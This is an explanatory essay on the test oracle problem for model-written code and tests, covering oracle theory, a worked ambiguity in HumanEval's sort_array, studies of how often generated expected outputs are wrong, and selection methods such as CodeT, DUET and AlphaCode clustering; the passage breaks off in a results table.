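# The test oracle problem when real interpreters run model-written tests

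## What a test oracle is, and what a passing test shows

A test oracle is whatever decides whether a program's output on a given input is correct. It can be a table of known answers, a second program, a formal description of the required behaviour, or a person reading the output. The oracle problem is the difficulty of knowing the correct output for a given input. Machines have generated test inputs for decades, but an input is of little use to a tester who does not know what the output should be.

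The problem now also arises with language models, which can write both a program and its tests from the same task description. An interpreter, the software that executes source code, can then run the tests on the program and report which ones pass. This shows what the code does without relying on the model's description of it, but the expected answers in the tests still come from the model.

A test case pairs an input with an expected output, the value the program should return according to the test. In Python a test case often fits on one line, such as `assert mult(2,3) == 6`. The newsletter essay *Oracle Testing* (2020), from Computer Things, separates two things such a line does, calling the program on an example and comparing the result with an expected value. The oracle is in the comparison, where 6 is the expected value.

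The specification is the written description of the task. For a small Python function, it is usually the docstring, a block of text under the function's first line. The intention is what the writer wanted the program to do. If the specification is incomplete or ambiguous, a program can follow it and still not do what the writer wanted.

### Origins and kinds of oracle

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 and traced the term "test oracle" to a 1978 paper by William Howden. Howden later defined the oracle as "an external mechanism which can be used to check test output for correctness", in a text that the tester Michael Bolton quotes in the DevelopSense post *Oracles Are About Problems, Not Correctness* (2015). Howden's examples were tables, hand-calculated values, simulated results, and informal design and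 requirements descriptions. When the same language model writes a program and its test, the test is external to the program, since it is a separate piece of text, but not to the model.

In a 1982 paper, Elaine Weyuker discussed what she called non-testable programs. People write these programs "to determine the answer in the first place", and wouldn't need them if they already knew the answer. The year before, she and a co-author had proposed a remedy called the pseudo-oracle, a second version of the program that a different team produces independently or writes in a different language. The tester then compares the outputs of the two versions. Weyuker also observed that a tester can often recognise a wrong result without knowing the right one. Bolton gives the example of the cosine, whose values lie between −1 and 1, so an output of 4.2 is wrong whatever the angle.

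Barr and colleagues sort the literature into four groups. The largest, with 317 publications, concerns specified oracles, which check a program against a formal specification such as a set of equations or an assertion (a condition that must hold at a certain point in the code). Assertions go back to Alan Turing, who, according to the survey, was the first to see the need to separate the tester from the developer and proposed assertions as a way for the two to communicate. Another 245 publications concern derived oracles, which the tester bases on other material: an earlier version of the program, a pseudo-oracle, the documentation, or metamorphic relations, which connect the outputs of several runs. Implicit oracles (76 publications) need no knowledge of the task, because they look for events that are almost always faults, such as a crash. A crash is not a fault, however, in a tool that is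 meant to crash other programs. The last 56 publications cover cases where no automatic oracle exists and a person has to judge the output, so researchers can only try to reduce that person's work.

The survey predates the language models that now write tests, but its classification of oracles still applies. A model that reads a docstring and writes down expected outputs produces a derived oracle, with documentation as the source. Barr and colleagues warn that such documentation is often partial and ambiguous, because people write it for other people and not for formal reasoning. The techniques they describe for handling this either convert the text into a formal specification or restrict the language in which people may write it. A language model instead picks one reading of the ordinary text, usually without indicating that others were possible. The interpreter adds a small implicit oracle,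 since a crash fails the test whatever the expected output was.

### What a pass means

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, a method in which one model writes both the candidate programs and the tests, give the usual definition. A program passes a test case if it runs on the input without errors and its output matches the expected output. Write *P* for the program, *x* for the input and *e* for the expected output, and a pass means

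*P*(*x*) = *e*.

Let *f*(*x*) be the output that the task's author intended, and assume for simplicity that each input has only one correct output. The program is correct on *x* if *P*(*x*) = *f*(*x*). A passing test establishes this only if the expected output is also right, that is, if *e* = *f*(*x*). The interpreter computes *P*(*x*) and compares it with *e*, but it cannot compute *f*, which exists only as the author's intention. The run therefore provides no evidence about whether *e* = *f*(*x*).

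By these equations, a pass means that the program's output and the expected output are either both right or both the same wrong value. A failure means that at least one of them is wrong, but the run does not indicate which. The same holds for specified oracles. Barr and colleagues describe an early system that ran a program's operations alongside equations that were supposed to govern them, where a disagreement meant a fault in the program or in the equation.

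An oracle can therefore be wrong in two ways. Kaner, in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, uses terms from decision theory for these errors. In a miss, the tester believes that a faulty program has passed, and in a false alarm, that a program has failed although it behaved properly. Barr and colleagues define the corresponding ideals using an imaginary "ground truth" oracle that always gives the right answer. An oracle is sound if the ground truth accepts everything the oracle accepts, so that there are no misses. It is complete if it accepts everything the ground truth accepts, so that there are no false alarms. They add that nobody can know the ground truth except in the most trivial cases, so the definitions are useful, but a tester can rarely check whether an oracle meets them.

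A correct expected output still covers only one input. *Testing against formal specifications* (Bernot, 1991) therefore treats test data as meaningful only when it comes with hypotheses about the program that justify inferring correctness from passing tests, and with an oracle that can decide whether the program meets its specification. Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of errors but never their absence has made the need for such hypotheses familiar. The need for an oracle is easier to overlook because every test already includes an expected output.

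Some testers would weaken the definition of an oracle for this reason. Kaner calls it a tool that helps you decide whether the program passed. Bolton calls it a means of recognising a problem, since he holds that no number of passing tests can prove a program correct. These definitions work well for a person who can look at a suspicious result and overrule it. When software selects a program, or trains a model, directly on test results, nobody is there to do that. The expected output alone decides whether a program passes, and its mistakes carry over into the selected program or the trained model.

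### Two readings of sort_array

The function `sort_array` in HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 hand-written Python problems, shows how this happens. Its docstring asks for a sorted copy of a list of non-negative integers, in ascending order if "sum( first index value, last index value)" is odd and in descending order if it is even. *RFG* (2025), a paper on diffusion language models, reproduces the docstring in full. (A different HumanEval function with the same name, *HumanEval Question 116* on the Artificial Analysis site, sorts numbers by the ones in their binary form.)

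One reader will add the first element to the last. Another will add up everything from the first element to the last. The second reading is not foolish, given that Python's own `sum` function adds up a whole list. In code, the two come out as follows:

```python
def sort_by_ends(array):
    if not array:
        return []
    return sorted(array, reverse=(array[0] + array[-1]) % 2 == 0)

def sort_by_total(array):
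    return sorted(array, reverse=sum(array) % 2 == 0)
```

The docstring ends with four examples. Both programs give these results on their inputs:

| Input | Sum of the ends | Sum of the whole list | `sort_by_ends` returns | `sort_by_total` returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [] | – | 0 | [] | [] |
| [5] | 10 | 5 | [5] | [5] |
| [2, 4, 3, 0, 1, 5] | 7 | 15 | [0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5] | [0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5] |
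| [2, 4, 3, 0, 1, 5, 6] | 8 | 21 | [6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0] | [0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6] |

Only the last row has a separating input, meaning an input on which two interpretations of the task give different outputs. On [5], one sum is even and the other is odd, but the outputs match because a one-element list is the same in either order. On the six-element list, the outputs match because both sums are odd.

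For any list of two or more elements, the two sums differ by the sum of the elements between the first and last. The two readings therefore give different results exactly when that sum is odd, unless all the elements are equal. The inner elements add up to 8 in the six-element list and 13 in the seven-element list. Roughly half of all lists of three or more random numbers will give different results under the two readings, so a test writer unaware of the ambiguity will still often choose such a list.

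The expected output in the docstring's last example is in descending order, so the right reading is to add only the first and last elements. A program in *Explain-then-Translate* (2023), a study of translation between programming languages, follows this reading. Chen and colleagues also call it the correct understanding, but their method, which removes the examples from the prompt, gave the top rank to programs that sum the whole list.

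Suppose now that a model has settled on the whole-list reading and writes both the program and a test:

```python
def sort_array(array):
    return sorted(array, reverse=sum(array) % 2 == 0)

assert sort_array([2, 4, 3, 0, 1, 5, 6]) == [0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6]
```

Python adds the seven numbers and gets 21. The remainder on division by 2 is 1, so `reverse` is false and the function returns the list in ascending order. The comparison is true, so the `assert` raises no error and a test runner would count one test passed. Python executes every step correctly, but the program does the opposite of what the task's author wanted for this input.

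If someone replaces this function with the correct program, `sort_by_ends`, and keeps the test, `sort_by_ends` returns the descending list and Python raises an `AssertionError`. The same expected output therefore causes a miss on the wrong program and a false alarm on the correct one. The test's input separates the two programs, but this did not help because the expected output came from the same misunderstanding as the code. Both programs would have passed a test with the six-element list as input and the ascending list as expected output.

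### Three kinds of error

The model's error in this example was neither a calculation mistake nor a programming mistake. Those mistakes also produce wrong outputs or wrong tests, but an interpreter handles them quite differently.

A miscalculated value is a wrong expected output from someone who understood the task. For example, a test writer adds 2 and 6, sees that 8 is even, and sorts the seven numbers in descending order, but leaves out the 1. The correct program fails this test. A faulty program would pass only if it also left out the 1, and it is hard to think of a natural bug that would do that.

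A slip can also occur in the code, when the programmer understands the task correctly but writes a program that does not do what was intended. *RFG* contains an example from LLaDA Instruct, a diffusion language model. The model's program correctly adds the first and last elements, but then sorts in descending order when the sum is odd and in ascending order when it is even, the reverse of what the task requires. On [2, 4, 3, 0, 1, 5] it returns the descending list, and a test with the docstring's expected output catches the error.

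The whole-list sum came from a misreading of the task. A misreading consistently affects every output that depends on the misread point. If only the program or only the test contains it, the two disagree on a separating input. With a shared misreading, they agree on separating inputs too, and further tests based on the same reading only add more passes. Rechecking the arithmetic doesn't help, because the arithmetic was right.

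A single test result does not always show which kind of error a program contains. On the seven-element list, the LLaDA program finds that 2 + 6 is even but has the two sort orders swapped, so it returns the list in ascending order. A tester who thought the whole list should be summed would expect the same output, so a test based on that misreading passes a program that interprets the task correctly but swaps the orders. The six-element list distinguishes the two faulty programs, because the LLaDA program returns it in descending order while the program that sums the whole list returns the correct answer.

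## Where a model's expected outputs come from, and what the interpreter adds

The expected output in the wrong test of `sort_array` came from a model's reading of the docstring. Models often write tests this way, but an expected output can also come from running code. *Large Language Models for Unit Testing* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a review of 105 papers, treats writing oracles for unit tests (tests of one small component, such as a function) as a separate task. A model can predict the output from the specification, run the program under test and save the result, or write a second program and run that.

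### Predicting, recording and recomputing

The model predicts an output by reading the docstring, choosing an input and working out the answer in text, without running any code. For the list [2, 4, 3, 0, 1, 5, 6], it must choose which numbers to add, add them, check whether the sum is even, and write out seven numbers in the right order. A pass means that the program's output matches the answer the model worked out. Because that answer does not come from the program, the test can catch a slip in the code, such as the swapped sort orders in LLaDA's program. It can also catch a program based on a misreading of the task, if the model read the task correctly when it wrote the test. But the model may miscalculate, and then a correct program usually fails.

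A recorded output is one that a tester or a tool obtains by running the program under test and saving whatever it returns. Programmers use such values in regression testing, to check that a change to a program has not altered behaviour that should stay the same. Write *P*₀ for the program at the time of recording and *P*₁ for the current version. The expected output is *P*₀(*x*), so a pass means

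*P*₁(*x*) = *P*₀(*x*).

On the day of the recording the two versions are identical, and the test passes whatever the program does, unless the output depends on something like the clock or a random number. A slip or a misreading that is already in the program goes into the expected output along with everything else. If a tester runs `sort_by_total` on the seven-element list and saves the result, the outcome is exactly the wrong test from the earlier example, although nobody has consulted the docstring. This test will fail if a programmer later swaps the sort orders by accident, which is useful. It will also fail if a programmer corrects the misreading. A recorded output can only reveal a change, and a person has to judge whether the change is a fault or a repair. (A model that sees the program before writing its tests can produce something similar by tracing the code, which makes the tests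 worse at detecting faults.)

Finally, the model can write a second program, *Q*, from the same specification and use *Q*(*x*) as the expected output. This is Weyuker's pseudo-oracle, except that no independent team writes *Q*. A pass means that *P*(*x*) = *Q*(*x*). The interpreter computes both values, so the model cannot miscalculate them, but *Q* can contain slips of its own. A slip in one program makes the outputs differ on every input it affects, unless the other program is wrong in the same way. A misreading is detected only if *P* and *Q* are based on different readings of the task, and even then the run does not show which program follows the docstring. Testers sometimes make *Q* slow but simple, because a simple program is easier to get right.

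### What the interpreter contributes

Python adds seven numbers correctly every time, and its integers have no fixed size limit. It also applies the language's actual rules, which can surprise readers. In Python, `-7 // 2` gives −4 because integer division rounds down, and `round(2.5)` gives 2 because Python rounds a half to the nearest even number. Writing 3 as the expected output of `round(2.5)` is a natural mistake for a model to make, and running the code once corrects it.

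Running the code probably helps more when it calls a library, because the result then depends on code that is usually absent from the prompt. *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?* (2025) finds that current models can often reason about the path a program takes through its code, but lists the behaviour of APIs, the functions a library offers to other programs, as a remaining difficulty. Running the library shows how those functions behave, at least in the installed version.

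Models can trace code in text, but unlike an interpreter, they become unreliable as the code gets more complex. In *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* (2025), models given a program and an input predicted the output correctly in an average of 72.3% of low-complexity problems and 36.1% of high-complexity ones. Their accuracy also depends on which model wrote the code, which makes no difference to an interpreter. In *ReMind* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 scored 85.5% on its own HumanEval programs but only about 48–55% on programs from other models. A program counted as a failure if the model got any of its test cases wrong.

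However, the rules of the language can differ from the requirements of the task. Suppose a task asks for halves to be rounded up and the program uses `round`, which returns 2 for 2.5. Anyone who records this output, or computes it with a second program that also uses `round`, will get 2 as the expected output. Python has calculated `round(2.5)` correctly, but the expected output is wrong because the task requires 3. Stating the requirement in the docstring does not help, because Python stores the docstring as text and does not check the function against it.

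Feedback from the interpreter has the same limit when a model uses it to improve tests. In *Synthesizing File-Level Data for Unit Test Generation with Chain-of-Thoughts via Self-Debugging* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 wrote test files for existing code and revised them over five rounds using the results of running them. The model was good at removing execution errors but remained weak on test cases that needed accurate assertions. This makes sense because the message for an execution error usually names the line and the kind of mistake, while a failed assertion only shows that two values differ.

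### How often predicted outputs are wrong

Researchers measure the accuracy of generated tests by running them on a reference solution, a program whose outputs they take as correct. If the reference solution fails a test, they count the test as wrong.

In *Quality Assessment of Python Tests Generated by Large Language Models*, Alves, Rocha and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o (through GitHub Copilot), Amazon Q Developer and Llama 3.3 to write unit tests for HumanEval problems. They gave each system two prompts per problem, one with a text description of the function and one with its correct code, and requested a test each time. They ran the resulting test suites with the benchmark's own code and counted 151 errors. Of these, 64.9% were assertion errors, where the function ran but did not return what the test expected. Another 11.3% were indentation errors, all from Amazon Q.

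The study also gives a percentage for each system, such as 6.6% for GPT-4o with text prompts, but these are shares of the 151 errors, not failure rates. If all 164 problems were run with both prompts on all three systems, there were 984 suites, and at most about 15% of them contained an error of any kind.

By the same arithmetic, 41 of the assertion errors came from text prompts and 57 from code prompts. A system given the correct code does not have to interpret a description, so most of the 57 were probably mistakes in tracing the code, and running the code would have prevented them. The 41 may include misreadings as well as miscalculations, which the study doesn't separate.

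Accuracy drops sharply on harder problems. In *Large Language Models as Test Case Generators*, Li and Yuan (2024) removed the examples from the problem descriptions so that models could not copy them, and kept up to five tests per problem. The reference solutions passed 84.6% of GPT-4's tests and 74.0% of GPT-3.5's on HumanEval, but 58.0% and 39.0% on 39 hard problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. Most of the wrong tests failed with assertion errors. GPT-4's tests still reached 88% of the lines of code in the reference solutions to the hard problems, so the trouble was mainly with the expected outputs rather than the inputs. Tests for real projects can be worse. *TestBench* (2024) found that about half of the generated tests that compiled for Java programs from open-source projects failed or crashed.

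A program normally has to pass a whole suite of tests, and even at 85 or 90% accuracy per test, many suites will contain a wrong expected output. In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked four models for ten tests per problem on HumanEval and MBPP, another collection of basic Python problems. Depending on the model and the benchmark, 77–90% of the expected outputs were right, but only 44–59% of the suites had no wrong outputs.

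GPT-4o's errors on HumanEval were concentrated in certain problems. It got 89.8% of its outputs right, so if the errors had fallen at random, only about a third of its ten-test suites would have been entirely correct (0.898 to the tenth power is 0.34). The actual share was 59%. Misreading a problem would produce this pattern, but so would a problem whose outputs are hard to calculate, and these figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

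Chen, Tao and colleagues then gave the models the details of each failed test and asked them to repair their programs. With its own tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from solving 94.5% of the HumanEval problems to 87.2% after two rounds. With the benchmark's tests, it rose to 97.6%. Most of its first programs were correct, so a failed test was more often a false alarm than a real fault, and the model changed programs it should have left alone. *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (2025) warns of the same danger. More of the programs were faulty on the harder problems of LiveCodeBench, a benchmark built from recent programming contests. GPT-4o gained two points there, but the other three models still did worse.

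In another experiment, the interpreter recorded variable values before and after each block of code, and the models searched this trace for faults without receiving expected outputs or verdicts. GPT-4o improved from 76.5% to 79.1% on an extended version of MBPP, while Llama 3 lost 1.6 points. I think most of the advantage comes from the fact that the trace cannot contain a wrong expected output, but the model still has to compare the trace with its own understanding of the task.

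All the models in these four evaluations date from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones probably miscalculate less, so the percentages are a poor guide to the accuracy of tests written today.

### Running generated code to predict outputs

If models are bad at calculating outputs, an interpreter can calculate them instead. Li and Yuan built TestChain to do this. The model first invents the inputs. It then works out the output for each input in up to five rounds, writing a short piece of Python in each round and receiving the result from a real interpreter. On the hard LeetCode problems, this raised the share of correct GPT-4 tests from 58.0% to 71.8%. The gain is the combined effect of using the interpreter and generating inputs separately from outputs.

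With this approach, a model may choose the right algorithm but make a small mistake in the code, so the interpreter computes the wrong output. *DUET* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) addresses this weakness by predicting outputs along two paths. Both begin with pseudocode, a step-by-step description of an algorithm in something close to ordinary language. On the direct path, the model translates the pseudocode into Python and the interpreter runs it. On the simulated path, the model works through the pseudocode in text and writes down the output it reaches. DUET collects ten outputs from each path and takes a vote.

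Write *D*(*o*) for the number of times the direct path gives the output *o*, and *S*(*o*) for the number of times the simulated path does. DUET chooses the output with the highest value of

*w*_D · *D*(*o*) + *w*_S · *S*(*o*).

Each weight is normally 1, but it rises to 2 if every valid output of that path is *o*. Suppose only four of the ten simulations produce a usable answer and all four give A, while the ten programs return B seven times and C three times. B would win a simple count by seven to four, but the four votes for A count double, so A wins by eight to seven. If both paths produce ten valid outputs, the doubling can't change the winner, because a unanimous path already has ten votes for its answer and no other answer can have more than ten. This may be why the weighting added at most 0.7 points in Han and colleagues' tests, and nothing for four of the six models. When the simulated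 outputs are not unanimous, the implementation falls back on an output that the model predicts directly from the problem description.

The main test was a LiveCodeBench task with 442 problems. The model receives a problem description and an input, but no code, and must give the correct output. GPT-4 Turbo scored 67.5% on the public leaderboard with single predictions. A majority vote over ten predictions reached 74.2%, a vote over the outputs of ten generated programs 75.5%, and DUET 81.1%. The paper's headline gain of 13.6 points is over single predictions. The gain over voting on program outputs, which is a fairer comparison, is 5.6 points. With ten votes each, running code beat plain reasoning by only 1.3 points. DUET has twenty votes, which might explain some of its lead. But a combination of two simulated paths, one through code and one through pseudocode, scored just 73.6%, so extra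 votes seem to help only when they come from a different kind of calculation.

The benefit also varied by model. Han and colleagues repeated the test on the 76 problems from January to April 2024, which the models below were unlikely to have seen in training. The figures are percentages of correct outputs, with voting in every column:

| Model | Predicted from the description | Running generated code | DUET |
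|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.4 | 74.3 | 81.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.0 | 46.3 | 53.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.5 | 71.5 | 78.3 |
| Mistral Large | 59.2 | 55.7 | 67.1 |

Each problem counts for 1.3 points here, so small differences mean little. Still, running code clearly helped the smallest model and may have hurt Mistral Large.

Two of the paper's examples show how each path can fail. One task asked how many digits to delete from 2245047 to make it divisible by 25. The answer is two, which leaves 22450. The pseudocode was correct, but when the model simulated it, the model counted two zeros in a number that has only one and concluded that no digits had to be deleted. Running the generated code gave the right answer. The other task was to rearrange an array into the smallest possible order using only certain swaps. The pseudocode was again correct, but the generated code did not sort the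 positions before putting the sorted values back into them. Running that code produced a wrong array, while the simulation produced a correct one.

Han and colleagues also divided the problems by whether GPT-4 Turbo's code was correct on all the test inputs. When the code was correct, running it gave the right output every time, by definition, while simulation scored 86.7% and DUET 97.3%. When the code was wrong, running it still gave the right output in 39.4% of cases, since a faulty program can be right on many inputs. Simulation scored 53.9% on these problems, and DUET scored slightly lower, at 51.1%, because it also counted the faulty programs' outputs as votes. In practice nobody knows which group a problem belongs to, and DUET's small loss on the wrong programs is acceptable given its gain on the correct ones.

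Expected outputs from generated code have a further drawback when used to choose between programs from the same model, because they then resemble recorded outputs. With Llama 3.1 8B on easy LiveCodeBench problems, this method selected a correct program 48.6% of the time, compared with 54.2% for outputs predicted from the description, as in CodeT, and 57.4% for DUET. Han and colleagues suggest that the test hardly separates the candidate programs when most are right, because nearly all of them match the expected output, and that the expected output is likely to be wrong when most candidates are wrong.

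A misreading is harder for DUET to handle than a coding mistake, because an error in the pseudocode can affect both paths. Han and colleagues recognise this risk but expect to keep it small by generating several versions of the pseudocode and using paths that tend to fail in different ways. That is plausible for an isolated slip. But if the pseudocode for `sort_array` mistakenly sums the whole list, the interpreter and the simulation should both produce the ascending list when neither makes a mistake of its own. More versions of the pseudocode help only if most of them contain the right reading.

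### Tasks defined by execution

Some questions can be answered entirely by running the program. *TREAT* (2025), a set of tests for code models, includes a task in which the model predicts a function's output for specific inputs. The evaluation software puts the prediction into an assertion, runs it, and marks the prediction correct if the assertion holds. The intended answer is whatever the function returns, so *f*(*x*) = *P*(*x*) by definition, and the interpreter is what Barr and colleagues call a sound and complete oracle for this task. This is true even if the function has bugs. If the question is what `sort_by_total` returns for the seven-element list, the correct answer is the ascending list, even though that contradicts the docstring. Such questions need no human-written answers, which is why training methods like Absolute Zero can generate them freely.

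"Does this compile?" is a question of the same kind. Running the compiler answers it for a given version and set of options, since a program compiles if the compiler accepts it. "Does this input reproduce the crash?" requires a little more care, since the program might crash for an unrelated reason. A tester or an automated tool can check whether the type of error and its location in the code match the original report.

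Even here, a single run is not always enough. Python can print the same set of strings in a different order each time the program starts, and a crash that depends on the timing of two processes may appear only once in a hundred runs. Fixing the environment or repeating the run solves most of these problems, and neither requires knowing what the program is for.

Running a program cannot establish whether it does what the user wanted, because that depends on the user's intention as well as on the program, the input and the machine. It is easy to replace this question with one that execution can answer. Suppose a user reports that a program crashes on an empty file, and a model changes it to return an empty table instead. Running the new version shows that the crash is gone, but the user may have wanted an error message saying that the file was empty, and would now get a blank result with no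 warning.

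## Choosing a program by its agreement with generated tests

A language model usually writes a different program each time it receives the same prompt, and one of these programs may be correct even if the first is not. Chen and colleagues measured this on HumanEval with code-davinci-002, the strongest version of OpenAI's early code model Codex in their study. When the model wrote one program per problem, it solved 47.0% of the problems, and when it wrote 100 per problem, at least one was correct for 92.1% of them. Always picking a correct program when there is one would therefore nearly double the success rate without improving the model.

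There is no trusted answer to compare the programs with, only generated tests that may be wrong. Running every program on every test in an interpreter gives a passing matrix, a table of ones and zeros that records which program passed which test. A selection rule has to choose a program using little more than this table.

### Counting tests or counting programs

The simplest rule is to choose the program that passes the most tests. If *e*ᵢⱼ is 1 when program *i* passes test *j* and 0 when it fails, this is the program with the largest sum of *e*ᵢⱼ over all tests. The rule works well if nearly all the tests are right. But every correct program fails a wrong test, and a faulty program may pass it.

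Another approach chooses programs by how many others produce the same outputs, so the generated tests need no expected outputs. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes a system for programming contests that wrote up to a million programs per problem but could submit only ten. AlphaCode first ran the programs on the example tests in the problem statement and discarded the roughly 99% that failed. Tens of thousands could still remain, and many did the same thing in different code. A separate model then wrote new test inputs. AlphaCode ran the remaining programs on these inputs, grouped programs with the same outputs, and submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest. Even an input that breaks the problem's rules is useful, because it can still reveal that two programs differ.

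Starting with the largest cluster worked best. The suggested reason is that correct programs tend to behave the same way, while wrong programs can fail in many ways. With 100,000 programs per problem, clustering raised the share of test problems that the largest model solved from 27.7% to 29.6%. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, clustering made no difference with 1,000 programs per problem but added about four percentage points with a million. Some of this gain comes from not submitting duplicates. A correct cluster only has to be among the ten largest, so these figures don't show how often the largest cluster is correct.

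Shi, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language to Code Translation with Execution*, had to choose a single program. Their method, MBR-Exec, compares every pair of programs, *p* and *q*, and gives the pair a loss ℓ(*p*, *q*). The loss is 0 if the two outputs match on every test input and 1 otherwise. MBR-Exec then chooses the program with the smallest total loss,

Σ ℓ(*p*, *q*), summed over all programs *q*.

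MBR stands for minimum Bayes risk, a general method for choosing the answer with the lowest expected error. If *p* is in a cluster of *k* out of *N* programs, its total loss is *N* − *k*, so the programs in the largest cluster always have the smallest loss. A program that crashes counts as different from every other program, including others that crash, so crashing programs cannot be chosen by forming a cluster.

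On Spider, a collection of questions for a model to translate into database queries, MBR-Exec chose a correct query 63.6% of the time, compared with 50.8% when the model wrote its most likely query. It needed only 25 candidates per question. The method requires test inputs but no expected outputs, which suits programming contests, where valid inputs are easier to obtain than correct answers. Part of the benefit came from avoiding programs that don't run. When Shi and colleagues removed those programs first, simpler selection rules also improved considerably.

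### How CodeT combines the two counts

CodeT chooses a program by how many tests it passes and how many other programs pass exactly the same tests, a rule called dual execution agreement.

1. The model receives the function header and the docstring, without the examples, and writes 100 programs. A high temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, keeps them varied.
2. In separate calls, the model writes the tests. The prompt contains the same header and docstring, a `pass` statement in place of the function's code, a comment asking to check the correctness of the function, and the word `assert`, which the model continues. CodeT takes 100 such samples and keeps up to five valid assertions from each, which gave about 400 tests per problem with the Codex models.
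3. An interpreter runs every program on every test.
4. CodeT groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. Each group, together with those tests, is a consensus set.
5. CodeT scores each consensus set by multiplying the number of programs by the number of tests, and returns any program from the set with the highest score.

If *S*ₓ is the group of programs and *S*ᵧ the tests they pass, the score is

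|*S*ₓ| · |*S*ᵧ|.

The idea comes from RANSAC, a 1981 algorithm for fitting a model to data in which many points are wrong. RANSAC picks a few points at random, fits a model to them, and counts how many other points agree with it. In CodeT, a program and a test it passes take the place of the randomly picked points. In the original description, these pairs are drawn at random, but with a few hundred tests it is easy to examine them all.

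Chen and colleagues assume that the programs and tests are independent random samples from the model, and that wrong programs are diverse enough that two of them rarely agree by chance. The separate calls partly support independence, because the model does not see any of the programs when it writes a test. But if programs and tests share a misreading, they agree because of it rather than by chance, which undermines both assumptions.

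### Four programs and five tests

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *B^4*, a theoretical study of selection rules, use a small example in which the task is to return the sum of *a* and *b*. It has four programs and five tests. The programs and tests below are one way to produce their passing matrix:

| Program returns | `f(1,2)==3` | `f(2,2)==4` | `f(0,0)==0` | `f(3,0)==0` | `f(2,3)==6` | Tests passed |
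|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `a + b` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| `b + a` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| `a * b` | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| `0` | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The two programs that add are correct, and the last two tests are wrong because their expected outputs are products instead of sums. The program that multiplies passes both wrong tests. It also passes two of the correct tests, because 2 + 2 = 2 × 2 and 0 + 0 = 0 × 0. It passes four tests in total, the most of any program in the table, so counting passes selects a wrong program.

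CodeT finds three consensus sets. The two adding programs pass the same three tests and score 2 × 3 = 6. The multiplying program scores 1 × 4 = 4, and the program that always returns 0 scores 1 × 2 = 2. CodeT therefore correctly picks one of the adding programs.

The result depends on how many times the model made each mistake. If it had written the multiplying program twice, that group would have scored 2 × 4 = 8 and been chosen, although the programs and tests would be no more correct.

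In their experiments, Chen and colleagues multiplied the number of tests by the square root of the number of programs, because they considered passing many tests more important than having many similar programs. A group then needs four times as many programs to double its score. In the example, the adding programs score √2 × 3, or about 4.2, and the multiplying program still scores 4, so the correct pair wins by much less than with the plain product. The square root did about as well as the plain product or better in all their comparisons.

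### CodeT's results in 2022

The table gives the percentage of HumanEval problems that the chosen program solved, for three versions of Codex:

| Method | code-cushman-001 | code-davinci-001 | code-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One program, no selection | 33.5 | 39.0 | 47.0 |
| Most tests passed | 29.9 | 35.0 | 58.4 |
| Largest cluster by outputs, as in AlphaCode | 39.6 | 41.6 | 55.1 |
| Largest group passing the same tests | 41.2 | 44.4 | 55.9 |
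| CodeT | 44.5 | 50.2 | 65.8 |
| At least one of 100 programs correct | 77.4 | 84.1 | 92.1 |

Counting passes worked well for the strongest model but did worse than no selection for the other two. The weaker models wrote worse tests, which probably explains most of this. The comparison is also slightly unfair, since the single program in the first row was sampled at temperature 0 and the 100 candidates at a higher temperature.

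Grouping programs by the tests they pass worked better than grouping them by their outputs, although both rules score a group only by the number of programs in it. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the many trivial programs that return nothing, 0 or an empty string whatever the input. These programs give identical outputs and can form a large cluster, but they pass few tests, and a program that passes none cannot belong to a consensus set.

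The gains were smaller on harder problems. On APPS, a collection of problems from coding websites, CodeT raised the share that code-davinci-002 solved from 27.2% to 34.6% at the introductory level but only from 1.8% to 2.2% at competition level. On CodeContests, a set of contest problems, the share rose from 0.7% to 2.1%. The model wrote 1,000 programs for each CodeContests problem, and 13.9% of the problems had at least one correct program, so CodeT failed to choose a correct program for most of the problems that had one.

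A real example from the problem statement was far more useful on CodeContests than the generated tests. When Chen and colleagues added one to the prompt, CodeT solved 3.2% of the problems. Discarding the programs that failed the example and choosing at random from the rest solved 9.9%. Choosing among the remaining programs with CodeT instead lowered this to 9.6%, which they attribute to poor generated tests. On the introductory APPS problems, where the generated tests were presumably better, CodeT added six percentage points after the same filter.

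Chen and colleagues call a test "toxic" if the reference solution fails it but at least one generated program passes it. In the addition example, `f(3,0)==0` and `f(2,3)==6` are both toxic. The test `f(2,3)==7` is also wrong, but none of the four programs passes it, so it adds nothing to any group's score. Tests with miscalculated outputs are often harmless for this reason, but tests based on a misreading of the task are more likely to be toxic because the same misreading also turns up in the programs. The Codex models wrote a smaller share of toxic tests than InCoder and CodeGen, the other two models in the study.

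With only ten test samples per problem and one assertion from each, CodeT achieved half of its full gain on HumanEval, raising code-davinci-002's score to 56.5%.

### When the wrong group wins

Chen and colleagues found 53 problems, out of the 164 in HumanEval, where code-cushman-001 had written a correct program but CodeT did not rank it first. The model wrote at least one correct program for 77.4% of the problems, or about 127, so CodeT chose wrongly in roughly two out of five cases where it could have succeeded.

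They read the 53 problems and attributed about 20% to ambiguous descriptions, corner cases that the tests did not cover, missing import statements and similar issues. They attributed the rest to the model misunderstanding the description. The model had still written at least one correct program for each of these problems, but too few of its programs and tests matched the correct reading.

They also publish the counts for several functions. The table shows the correct group and the main incorrect group in five cases. Each score is the number of tests multiplied by the square root of the number of programs.

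| Function | Correct group | Wrong group | Score, correct | Score, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `below_zero` | 79 programs, 248 tests | 6 programs, 255 tests | 2,204 | 625 |
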